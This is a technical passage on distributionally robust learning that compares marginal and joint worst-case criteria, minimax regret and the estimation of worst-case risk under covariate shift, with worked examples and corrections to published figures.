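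The marginal and joint criteria disagree for every $\alpha$ between 0.14 and 0.8, not only at $\alpha=0.2$. For $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1, the marginal worst case is $0.10+0.04/\alpha$ for A and $0.12+0.024/\alpha$ for B, so B is better at every $\alpha$ below 0.8. The joint criterion prefers A whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.14, and for smaller values both classifiers have a joint worst case of 1.

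### Why the joint criterion follows the average error

Hu and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that this happens for every pair of classifiers under the 0-1 loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) when an f-divergence bounds the joint set. Call a classifier's worst-case error over that set its adversarial risk. If the first classifier's adversarial risk is below 1, it is lower than the second's exactly when the first has the lower average error. If the first classifier's adversarial risk is 1, every classifier with an equal or higher average error also has an adversarial risk of 1.

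The proof begins by reducing the adversary's choice to two numbers. Under the 0-1 loss, all errors count the same. Take any admissible weights and replace the weights on the errors by their average, and the weights on the correct cases by theirs. The expected loss stays the same, and because $f$ is convex the divergence cannot increase. So the adversary needs only one weight $r_1$ for errors and one weight $r_0$ for correct cases. If $e$ is the average error, the problem becomes

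$$\max\; e\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad e f(r_1)+(1-e)f(r_0)\le\delta,\qquad e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1,$$

with both weights non-negative. The model enters only through $e$. Hu and colleagues then show that the maximum rises with $e$ until it reaches 1, where all the weight is on errors. A developer who tunes a setting such as regularization strength by this worst case will therefore end up with the setting that has the lowest average error on the training distribution.

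For CVaR the same conclusion takes one line. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that the joint worst case under the 0-1 loss is

$$J_\alpha=\min\Big\{1,\frac{e}{\alpha}\Big\},$$

which never decreases as $e$ grows. The cap at 1 creates ties between classifiers with different average errors. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, extends the result to quantiles of the loss and to exponentially tilted averages, among other criteria. The common reason is that a loss with only two values has a distribution that its mean determines completely. Any criterion that depends only on this distribution is a function of the average error.

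The marginal worst case depends on the distribution of the conditional risk, which the average error doesn't determine. In the A/B example, the group error rates vary between 0.10 and 0.30, and a classifier can trade an error in one group for an error in the other. Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the joint adversary, whose weights on different pairs are "not tied together". The averaging step in the proof fails if all cases in a group must share one weight, because errors and correct cases in the same group can no longer have different weights.

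The Pearson divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, makes the comparison easy to compute. As long as no weight has to fall below zero, the worst case within radius $\delta$ is the mean error plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the error across the units that the adversary can weight separately. With $\delta=0.5$ and a separate weight on each case, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, and the worst case is 0.385 for A and 0.392 for B. With one weight per group, the standard deviation of the group error rates is 0.080 for A and 0.048 for B, so the worst cases are 0.197 and 0.178, and B is better. The category weights that Hu and colleagues proposed are of this second kind, with one weight shared by all cases in a category.

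Restricting the adversary to inputs does not always tie the weights on errors to the weights on correct cases. Zhai and colleagues assume that every input has one true label, so a deterministic classifier has a conditional risk of either 0 or 1 at each input. If the adversary may reweight every input separately, the marginal criterion then ranks classifiers by average error, as the joint criterion does. A different ranking requires noisy labels, core attributes coarse enough to mix errors with correct cases, or a loss with more than two values.

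Randomizing the classifier also reduces the pessimism, and Zhai and colleagues chose this approach. Suppose five models have an average accuracy of 90%, at least four of them are right on every example, and one of the five is picked at random for each prediction. The expected loss on any example is then at most 0.2, and the average loss over the worst 10% of examples is 0.2. A single model with 90% accuracy has an average loss of 1 over its worst 10%. The adversary must average over the random choice of model, just as the marginal adversary must average over the labels.

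These results concern the error rate, but most classifiers are trained with a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues found that the joint set does little better in that case. If the model class contains every measurable function, some solution of the joint problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For restricted model classes with a single real-valued output, such as binary classifiers, any stationary point of the joint objective on a sample is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large losses relatively more. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and does not in general make its error rate robust. In regression, where training and evaluation use the same loss, a steeper loss can make the model robust in that loss, but outliers remain a problem.

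### A regression with noise on one side

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the sets with a regression line through the origin. The input is a single number, the prediction is $\theta x$ and the loss is absolute error. With probability 0.15 the input is uniform on $[-1,0]$ and the outcome is exactly $|x|$. With probability 0.85 the input is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the outcome is $x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The best slope is $-1$ for the left group and 1 for the right group, so no single line fits both.

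According to the paper, ordinary training chooses $\theta=1$, and the best uniform performance is near $\theta=0$, where the two groups have similar losses. The stated model does not give these slopes. On the left the loss at $x$ is $(1+\theta)|x|$, which averages $(1+\theta)/2$. On the right it averages the mean of $|(1-\theta)u+\varepsilon|$ with $u$ uniform on $[0,1]$. Writing $c=1-\theta$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal, this integrates to

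$$\frac{(1+c^2)\big(\Phi(c)-\tfrac12\big)+c\,\varphi(c)}{c}.$$

At $\theta=0$ the losses are not similar: 0.50 on the left and 0.92 on the right. Both are about 0.82 near $\theta=0.63$. The average loss over all the data is lowest near $\theta=0.66$, not at 1. Both of the paper's slopes would be correct if the right group had no noise. The right group's loss would then be $(1-\theta)/2$, which equals the left group's loss at $\theta=0$, and the average loss would be lowest at $\theta=1$.

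The two worst cases at $\alpha=0.15$ follow from the same model by finding the threshold numerically:

| Slope $\theta$ | Left loss | Right loss | Marginal worst 15% | Joint worst 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the paper's uniform fit) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 0.375 (lowest marginal worst case) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 0.63 (equal group losses) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.66 (lowest average loss) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
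| 0.73 (lowest joint worst case) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| 1 (the paper's ordinary fit) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.89 |

The paper's main point still holds after the correction. The joint worst case is 1.6 to 1.9 times the marginal one at every slope in the table. The joint objective is also the wrong one for the left group, because its best slope, 0.73, gives that group a higher loss than ordinary training does. At that slope, about 85% of the joint adversary's worst cases lie on the right, which matches the right group's share of the population. Most of them are worst cases because of a large draw of $\varepsilon$, which no slope could have predicted.

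Minimizing the marginal worst case lowers the slope to 0.375 and the left group's loss to 0.69. The worst 15% of inputs lie at the two far ends, about a third below $x=-0.67$ and the rest above $x=0.88$, because the conditional risk grows with distance from zero on both sides. This set differs from the left group, even though that group has exactly the minimum size. A modeller who cared only about the two groups would choose a slope of 0.63 instead. Noise also remains in the marginal objective. It keeps the conditional risk on the right at 0.80 or more at any slope, and noise that differs between inputs in this way can influence which model the objective selects.

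### Unlucky groups and hidden traits

Duchi and colleagues connect the gap to "gerrymandering", a political term for drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result, which they take from research on fairness across subgroups. The joint adversary chooses a group after seeing the losses, so the group may have a high observed loss only because its members had unlucky labels. Guarding against such a group makes the guarantee more pessimistic without protecting any particular people, since new labels for the same inputs would put different people in the group. A group with a high expected loss, however, would still do badly with new labels.

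The argument requires that variation that looks random within a group really is random. Suppose that income is not recorded, and that classifier A's error rate of 0.30 in the smaller group is an average of 0.10 for the half with a steady income and 0.50 for the half without one, which makes up 10% of the population. If the model is later used only on people without a steady income, its error rate will be 0.50, but the marginal worst case at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.30. The marginal criterion treats the difference between the halves as noise and averages over it. The joint worst case covers this population because the joint set allows the distribution of labels given the inputs to change.

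The worry is more serious for predictions of reoffending than for labels from human annotators. The joint criterion also has the practical advantage that it uses the losses of individual examples, with no need to estimate the conditional risk.

Input and label shifts can also compound each other. *Structured Credal Learning* describes a "gating effect", in which the input shift determines how much disagreement about labels contributes to the total uncertainty. An input shift that seems harmless can therefore increase the total uncertainty substantially, and bounding each shift separately can miss this.

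The joint guarantee may be uninformative. For classifier A at $\alpha=0.1$, the joint worst-case error is 1, which is above the 0.50 error that people without a steady income would experience. But it is also 1 for every other deterministic classifier with an average error of 10% or more, including one that makes far fewer errors on those people.

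## When does guarding against input shifts change the trained model?

In the regression with noise on one side, minimizing the worst case over input shifts lowered the slope of the fitted line from 0.66 to 0.375, because one slope had to fit both groups. Adding a second slope for negative inputs removes this conflict. Given enough data, ordinary training then finds slopes of 1 on the right and −1 on the left, and the left group's loss falls to zero. The average loss over the worst 15% of inputs is 0.80, compared with at least 1.00 for any single slope. The remaining 0.80 is label noise that no model can predict, so robust training cannot improve on ordinary training for this larger model.

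### A prediction that is best at every input

The general argument is short. Suppose the model class contains parameters $\theta^*$ whose conditional risk is the lowest in the class at every input:

$$R_{\theta^*}(x)\le R_\theta(x)\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and all }x.$$

If an input distribution $Q_X$ puts no probability on inputs that the training distribution never produces, averaging both sides of $R_{\theta^*}(x)\le R_\theta(x)$ over $Q_X$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[R_{\theta^*}(X)]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[R_\theta(X)]$, so $\theta^*$ has the lowest expected loss under $Q_X$. Since this holds for every such $Q_X$, $\theta^*$ also minimizes the worst-case expected loss over any set of these distributions.

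With enough data, ordinary training finds a solution that is just as good as $\theta^*$. Let $\bar\theta$ minimize the expected loss under the training distribution. Then $\mathbb{E}_P[R_{\bar\theta}(X)-R_{\theta^*}(X)]$ cannot be positive, but the quantity inside the brackets is never negative, so it must be zero for almost every training input. Therefore $\bar\theta$ has the same expected loss as $\theta^*$ under every covariate shift within the training support. The argument does not cover shifts outside the support, because two models can agree on every input seen in training and differ elsewhere.

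For squared loss, the conditional risk of a prediction $f(x)$ is $(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x])^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) calls a regression model correctly specified when its class includes this function. For models that predict a probability distribution over labels, Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that the expected log-loss of a parameter exceeds that of the true parameter by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is non-negative at every $x$. Weights change how much each input counts in the average loss, but in a correctly specified class the same parameter is best at every input, so the class needs no weights in the limit, as Shimodaira found in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

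Real training stops short of the limit, and the density ratio then controls the damage. Write $e(x)=R_\theta(x)-R_{\theta^*}(x)$ for the excess risk of the trained model at $x$. For a subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$, the ratio $L$ is at most $1/\alpha$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[e(X)]=\mathbb{E}_P[L(X)e(X)]\le\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[e(X)].$$

If the average excess over the best possible predictions is 0.005, the excess in any group that makes up a tenth of the population is at most 0.05. In a correctly specified class, more data drives both the average excess and this bound towards zero. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this kind of density-ratio argument as classical for correctly specified regression, but calls the understanding of how covariate shift interacts with misspecification "fairly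 immature". In a misspecified class, the average excess has a floor that no amount of data lowers, and the bound for a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population is at least $1/\alpha$ times that floor.

### Testing whether one model is enough

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, study when misspecification is bad enough to matter. They call a model like $\theta^*$ a pointwise dominator and think that real data almost never allow one. Their weaker requirement is a dominant strategy, meaning a model with the lowest expected loss under every reweighting the adversary may use, even if it is not the best at each input. A straight line fitted to a gently curved function is nearly a dominant strategy, because it is never far from the truth and so no reweighting can raise its loss much above the best possible. A straight line fitted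 to a cubic can fall well short of one, because another line may fit far better on a short interval where the test data happen to concentrate.

Suppose the weights depend linearly on the adversary's parameters and equal weights lie in the interior of the permitted set. Then if any dominant strategy exists, meaning a model with the lowest loss under every permitted weighting, the unweighted solution is one too. The unweighted solution's loss minus the dominant model's loss is linear in the weights, never negative on the permitted set, and zero at equal weights. If this difference were positive anywhere in the set, it would be negative on the opposite side of equal weights, so it must be zero throughout, and the two models have the same loss under every permitted weighting.

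A practical way to check whether a dominant strategy exists is to train one model robustly and another by ERM, then compare their worst-case losses. If the losses differ, no dominant strategy exists, and weighting can help under some of the permitted shifts. Equal losses do not quite prove that one exists, although Wen and colleagues consider the exceptions contrived and found none in their experiments.

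In simulations with 500 points, the two worst-case losses of a linear model were very close for every adversary tested when the truth was linear. When the truth was cubic, a gap appeared even for adversaries of moderate strength. With linear models fitted to ten real data sets, the gap was statistically significant for two, one on liver disorders and one on the fuel consumption of cars. Importance weighting lowered the test loss on those two data sets. On the others it made no significant difference, and sometimes it raised the loss. Replacing the linear model with a Gaussian kernel model, which can fit curves, made the two significant gaps disappear.

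The count of two data sets in ten depends on the strength of the adversary, which Wen and colleagues deliberately set to medium. They report that no data set needs correction with a weak adversary and that all of them do with a strong one. Their data sets are also small, with between 208 and 1,523 cases, so the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that none exists. The kernel result is more useful to a modeller because it suggests trying a richer model class before a robust objective.

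### Few examples, penalties and early stopping

A class can contain the right answer and still leave a region badly estimated. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, put a number on this. For a correctly specified parametric model and $n$ training examples, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood on the target is of order

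$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices under the training and target inputs, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the parameters. In linear regression with $d$ standard normal inputs, moving the target mean by a vector $v$ and keeping the spread the same gives a trace of $\|v\|^2+d$. With $d=10$ and a shift of length 5, the error is 3.5 times what it would be without a shift.

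Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method that learns from the same data can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their upper bound for weighted maximum likelihood is larger and also requires a bounded density ratio. In some misspecified problems, however, the weighted estimate converges to the right answer and the unweighted one does not. Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are approximately well specified, but their theorem assumes a unique minimum and an invertible Fisher information matrix, and a network with more parameters than data points usually has neither.

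For more flexible model classes, ERM can be suboptimal under covariate shift. Ge and colleagues cite Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023), who showed this for reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, a standard family of smooth functions. If the density ratio is bounded, which a minimum subpopulation size $\alpha$ guarantees, adding a ridge penalty of the right strength makes ERM optimal again for many of these spaces, without weighting the data.

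The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in a model that stores one number $c_k$ for each of several input types. Let $p_k$ be the share of type $k$, $\bar y_k$ its average label in the sample and $w_k$ its weight, and minimize

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k\,(c_k-\bar y_k)^2+\lambda\sum_k c_k^2.$$

If $\lambda=0$, the solution is $c_k=\bar y_k$ for any positive weights. A type with a share of 1% in a sample of 500 has about five examples, and its estimate is equally shaky however heavily the objective counts them. If $\lambda>0$, the solution is

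$$c_k=\frac{w_kp_k}{w_kp_k+\lambda}\,\bar y_k.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty shrinks the rare type's estimate to half its average label, while the estimate for a type with a 50% share stays at 98% of its average label. Giving the rare type a weight of 10 raises its estimate to 91% of its average label. Weights matter here because the penalty, like misspecification, stops the model from reaching the best prediction for every type.

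Early stopping has a similar effect. If gradient descent on the unpenalized objective starts from zero and takes very small steps, then after time $t$

$$c_k(t)=\bar y_k\big(1-e^{-2w_kp_kt}\big).$$

At $t=50$, the model's prediction for the rare type has moved 63% of the way to that type's average label with weight 1, and over 99.9% of the way with weight 10. With further training, the prediction converges to the average label under either weight.

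Reweighting the training data can also change which features a fitted model uses. Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, consider a manufacturer who must decide which sensors to build into a device before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer later fits a linear model with an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and which coefficients are non-zero can depend on the input distribution. Their method discards a sensor only if its coefficient is provably zero however each training weight varies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$.

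### Networks that fit every training point

Large neural networks can often drive the loss on every training example to zero, or close to it. If $\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=0$ for all $i$ and losses cannot be negative, then every weighted sum of the training losses is zero. The worst case over the weights is also zero, so every network that fits the training data perfectly minimizes the robust objective. Such a network may still do badly on new cases from a rare subpopulation, but its training losses can't be used to predict this.

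Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this consequence in several architectures and tasks. Weighting had a strong effect early in training, which then faded. For most of the weight ratios they tried, from 256:1 to 1:256, the networks ended up indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication with synthetic data and image classes of unequal size, reached the same conclusion. It weighted classes instead of inputs, but the argument about zero losses applies to both.

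In classification, the losses approach zero without reaching it, and the effect of weighting them fades as training continues. For a confidently correct prediction, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the amount by which the right class leads. Multiplying this loss by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(m-\log w)}$, which is the loss of an example whose margin is smaller by $\log w$. For $w=256$, that is about 5.5. This is a large change when margins are around 1 or 2, but a network that separates its training data can keep increasing its margins, so this fixed offset matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory from margins and the tendency of gradient descent to reach some perfect fits rather than others.

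With squared loss and a linear model that has more parameters than examples, the weights don't affect where training ends. Each gradient step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the parameters can move from their starting point only within the span of those inputs. Exactly one perfect fit can be reached this way, so the weights change only the path to it, even if an adversary resets them at every step. Ge and colleagues credit Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar (2022) with the general result that, for such linear models, a reweighting algorithm that reaches zero training error gives the same result as ERM.

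Importance weights affect the trained network again when something keeps it from fitting the training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, restores part of the effect. The margin argument suggests that this happens because small parameters limit the margins, so the offset of $\log w$ still matters. Dropout did not interact with the weights as the L2 penalty did. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also lists batch normalization as a partial remedy and notes the role of early stopping. The L2 penalty is hard to use because its strength now determines how much the importance weights count. Byrd and Lipton call this perplexing and ask how anyone should choose the penalty for a given set of weights. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who in 2019 trained networks to perform well on the worst-off of several groups,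 put the importance of regularization in their paper's subtitle.

### Noisy labels still attract the adversary

Londschien objects to ranking groups by their risk because a high risk may reflect only noisy outcomes. This objection has consequences for training when the model class is misspecified.

Suppose there are two equally common types of input and the model must make the same prediction $c$ for both, with squared loss. Type A's labels have mean 0 and variance 4, and type B's label is always 1. The conditional risks are $4+c^2$ for A and $(1-c)^2$ for B. At $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary can put all the weight on one type, and it chooses A whenever $c>-1.5$. The worst-case risk is then $4+c^2$, which is lowest at $c=0$.

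Regret is the loss above the best achievable. If a share $q$ of the shifted population is type B, the best constant prediction is $q$, and predicting $c$ has regret $(c-q)^2$. The largest regret over all $q$ between 0 and 1 is the larger of $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, which is lowest at $c=0.5$.

| | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for type A | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Risk for type B | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Average risk | 2.50 | 2.25 |
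| Worst-case risk, $\alpha=0.5$ | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Worst-case regret, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0 lowers type A's loss, which is more than 4, by only 0.25 and quadruples type B's loss. The robust solution moves towards A as A's label variance $v$ grows. It is $(1-v)/2$ for $v$ up to 1 and 0 for larger $v$, where the model ignores type B completely. The regret solution is 0.5 for every $v$. Ordinary training also gives 0.5 here, but only because the types are equally common. With shares of 80% for A and 20% for B and $\alpha=0.2$, ordinary training gives 0.2, while the robust solution is still 0 and the regret solution is still 0.5.

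With a separate prediction for each type, the class is well specified and ERM predicts 0 for A and 1 for B. The worst-case objective at $\alpha=0.5$ equals 4 whenever the prediction for A is 0 and the prediction for B is between −1 and 3, because the risk for B is then no higher than the risk for A. ERM's solution is therefore robust, but optimizing the robust objective may return a model that is needlessly inaccurate for B, the less noisy type.

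The noise level can affect the worst-case distribution in Duchi and colleagues' regression example, although they write that it does not. When the standard deviation of the noise on the right doubles from 1 to 2, ERM chooses a slope of about 0.33, while minimizing the marginal worst case at $\alpha=0.15$ gives about 0.75. The robust line lowers the worst-case loss from 1.67 to 1.61, but it raises the loss on the left group, the 15% minority that the method should protect, from 0.66 to 0.87. More than nine-tenths of the worst-case inputs are now on the right, where most of the loss is noise.

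If the label is a function of the input, there is no such noise to attract weight. Putting more weight on noisy groups can also be reasonable. A modeller who must keep every group's absolute loss below some limit has reason to care about type A's loss of 4.25, even if little of it is avoidable.

### Minimizing regret instead of loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, replace the worst-case loss by the worst-case regret:

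$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta')]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the lowest loss any model in the class can achieve under $Q$. Subtracting it removes the noise, which adds the same amount to every model's loss.

Their example resembles the one above. One distribution always produces 0.1, the other is a fair coin between 0 and 1, and the model may predict 0.3 or 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives an expected squared loss of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst-case loss is lower (0.26 versus 0.29), but its worst-case regret is 0.21. The regret criterion selects 0.3, which has a worst-case regret of 0.03.

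Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours DRO. One model has losses of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, another has slightly more than 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second, and a third has 0 and 1. Because the third model has no loss on the first distribution, the other two have regrets of about 0.5 there. The regret criterion narrowly picks the first model, despite its loss of 0.9 on the second distribution, while DRO picks the second model, which they call arguably the right choice. Regret is a sensible criterion only if the best model for each distribution is a sensible benchmark, and they warn that these best models may vary greatly because of overfitting.

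Minimizing worst-case regret gives a guarantee on every distribution in the set at once. If the weights are at most $B$ and the losses are bounded and vary smoothly with the predictions, the trained model's regret on each distribution exceeds the best achievable worst-case regret by at most order $B/\sqrt n$. For squared loss and a convex class of functions, this excess shrinks to order $B/n$ when some model has almost no regret on any of these distributions. DRO cannot guarantee this faster rate, because its worst-case loss approaches the optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$ in at least one case that satisfies the same assumptions. A scaled version of the method divides each regret by a factor that grows with the weights, which tightens the guarantee for distributions close to the training data.

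The method treats training as a repeated game. It first finds the best model for each candidate weighting. Then, in each round, it fits a model to the current mixture of weightings and increases the share of those on which that model has high regret. This requires a finite list of weightings and a procedure that can solve any weighted training problem. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. If each of ten regions may or may not double in frequency, the list has 1,024 entries before normalization, and each needs its own trained model. Agarwal and Zhang suggest running as many rounds as the square of the sample size, which means a million training runs for 1,000 examples. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses the computation with stochastic algorithms for the same kind of objective.

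The full set of subpopulations above a minimum size gives infinitely many weightings. If inputs and labels may shift together, the inner maximization still has a closed form like CVaR's, with the difference between two models' losses in place of the loss. Agarwal and Zhang note that this closed form does not work for covariate shift, and leave better methods for that case to future work. Using regret does not help a network that fits its training data perfectly either, because its training loss and its regret are both zero under every weighting.

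## How can a model be trained this way when each input has only one label?

Training against input shifts requires minimizing a formula that contains the conditional risk $\mu(x)$. Training data usually have only one label for each input, and therefore one loss $\ell_i$, which is above or below $\mu(X_i)$ depending on which label was observed.

The obvious shortcut is to put $\ell_i$ where the formula has $\mu(X_i)$:

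$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

But this shortcut is the sample version of the joint worst case $J_\alpha$, so more data only brings it closer to $J_\alpha$. For the classifier whose only errors come from the one label in ten that is wrong at random, the shortcut at $\alpha=0.1$ gives a value near 1 instead of 0.1.

Single labels don't cause this problem when the weights are fixed in advance. Importance weighting towards a known population multiplies each loss by a weight that depends only on the input, so an unlucky label is no more likely to get a high weight than a lucky one, and the noise averages out. In DRO, the adversary chooses the weights based on the losses, so it can give more weight to examples with unlucky labels.

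### Several labels for the same input

One remedy is to collect replicate labels, meaning several independent labels for the same input. Duchi and colleagues draw $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, and average the $m$ losses before applying the threshold:

$$\widehat W=\min_{\eta\in[0,M]}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell(\theta;(X_i,Y_{ij}))-\eta\Big)_+\Big\}.$$

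If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then for any fixed model and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\widehat W-W_\alpha\big|\;\le\;C\,\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{\min\{m,n\}}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. The proof separates two errors. One comes from seeing $n$ inputs instead of the whole population, and shrinks like $M/\sqrt n$. The other comes from averaging $m$ losses instead of knowing $\mu(X_i)$, and shrinks like $M/\sqrt m$. The function $(t-\eta)_+$ never changes faster than $t$ does, so neither error grows when it passes through the threshold. The factor $1/\alpha$ in front then multiplies both.

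In the mislabelling example, the second error shrinks slowly as the number of labels per input grows. With unlimited inputs and $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate is 1 with one label per input, 0.38 with five, 0.28 with ten and 0.16 with a hundred, while the true value is 0.1. Every input has the same conditional risk, so any difference between the averages is noise, and the threshold selects the inputs whose averages noise has raised most. The error is smaller in other problems, because noise has little effect at inputs whose conditional risk is far from the threshold.

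For a total of $N$ labels, the bound is smallest when $m$ and $n$ both equal $\sqrt N$, and the error is then of order $N^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 labels, that means 100 inputs with 100 labels each, so the worst tenth consists of ten inputs. The bound covers a model fixed beforehand, but not one that training selected from many candidates because its estimated worst case was low.

Replication is feasible when people produce the labels, because several annotators can judge the same sentence. It is usually impossible when $X$ describes one person and $Y$ is what happened to that person. Duchi and colleagues therefore treat the replicate estimator as a gold standard that few applications can achieve. Replicates are available, however, when the adversary may reweight only a few coarse categories, such as hospitals, because patients in the same hospital serve as replicates for one another.

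### Weights that depend only on the input

For unique inputs, Duchi and colleagues begin by rewriting the troublesome term. For any threshold $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]=\sup_{h:\mathcal X\to[0,1]}\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell-\eta)\big].$$

Since $h$ depends only on the input, averaging over the labels replaces $\ell$ with $\mu(X)$, and the expectation on the right-hand side becomes $\mathbb{E}[h(X)(\mu(X)-\eta)]$. The best $h$ is 1 where $\mu(x)$ exceeds $\eta$ and 0 elsewhere. At the best threshold $\eta$, if $\mu(X)$ equals $\eta$ with probability zero, $h/\alpha$ is the adversary's density ratio.

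This form no longer contains the conditional risk. For any fixed function $h$, the sample average of $h(X_i)(\ell_i-\eta)$ is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, even with one label per input. But taking the supremum over all $h$ brings the difficulty back. If no two inputs in the sample are identical, $h$ can take any allowed value at each of them, so the best $h$ for the sample is 1 exactly where $\ell_i>\eta$, which gives joint DRO again.

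The supremum therefore has to run over a smaller class $\mathcal H$, one whose functions cannot give a high weight to an unlucky example without also giving a high weight to its neighbours:

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\;\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(X_i)\,(\ell_i-\eta)\Big\}.$$

Nearby examples can stand in for repeated labels of the same input. This works to the extent that nearby inputs have similar conditional risks, so the distance between inputs must be defined in a way that makes this similarity plausible. For example, changing one feature's units from metres to millimetres can change which examples are neighbours.

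### Three classes of functions

Duchi and colleagues compared three versions of $\mathcal H$ in simulations because there was no standard choice and little theory to guide them.

The kernel version uses functions with values between 0 and 1 from a ball in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. These functions are sums of bumps centred on data points, and limiting the norm keeps them smooth. The training problem is convex when the loss is convex, and it needs only one extra variable per example, although the table of kernel values between examples still has $n^2$ entries. Wen and colleagues had earlier used kernel functions as adversarial weights, but according to Duchi and colleagues, such weights give no guarantee for unobserved subpopulations, even with unlimited data.

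The bounded Hölder version takes functions with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy

$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le \big(L\,\|x-x'\|\big)^{p-1},\qquad 1<p\le2.$$

Here $L$ is a smoothness constant and no longer a density ratio. For $p=2$, the condition is that $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

Both of these classes contain only some of the functions from $\mathcal X$ to $[0,1]$, so in the population they give a lower bound on the worst case. Minimizing a lower bound gives no general protection, because the model may do badly on a subpopulation whose edge is too sharp for any function in the class. The Hölder class protects against subpopulations that blend gradually into the rest. Suppose the logarithms of the training density and of the subpopulation's density both change by at most $c$ per unit of distance. The ratio of the subpopulation's density to the training density is at most $1/\alpha$,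 so it changes by at most $2c/\alpha$ per unit. (The paper gives $c/\alpha$, which counts only one of the two densities.) The function $h$ that selects the subpopulation is $\alpha$ times this ratio, so the class contains $h$ when $p=2$ and $L=2c$.

The $L^p$ Hölder version gives up on the exact worst case and aims at the upper bound that replaces the mean excess over $\eta$ by its $L^p$ norm. That norm has a variational form too:

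$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}=\sup_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)(\ell-\eta)\big]\;:\;h\ge0,\ \mathbb{E}[h(X)^q]\le1\Big\},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and the function that attains it is

$$h^*(x)=\frac{(\mu(x)-\eta)_+^{p-1}}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p]\big)^{1/q}}.$$

If $\mu$ is smooth, then $h^*$ is smooth too, so a class of smooth functions can contain it. The best $h$ for the exact worst case lacks this smoothness. Restricting $h$ to a class that contains $h^*$ loses nothing, and the result is still an upper bound on the worst case.

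| Class | What it bounds in the population | Extra variables | Result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ball | Lower bound | $n$ | Degrades least as inputs gain dimensions, but highest excess loss |
| Bounded Hölder | Lower bound | $n^2$ | Near the optimum at the $\alpha$ used in training |
| $L^p$ Hölder | Upper bound, if $L$ is large enough | $n^2$ | Near the optimum, and still reasonable at a smaller $\alpha$ |

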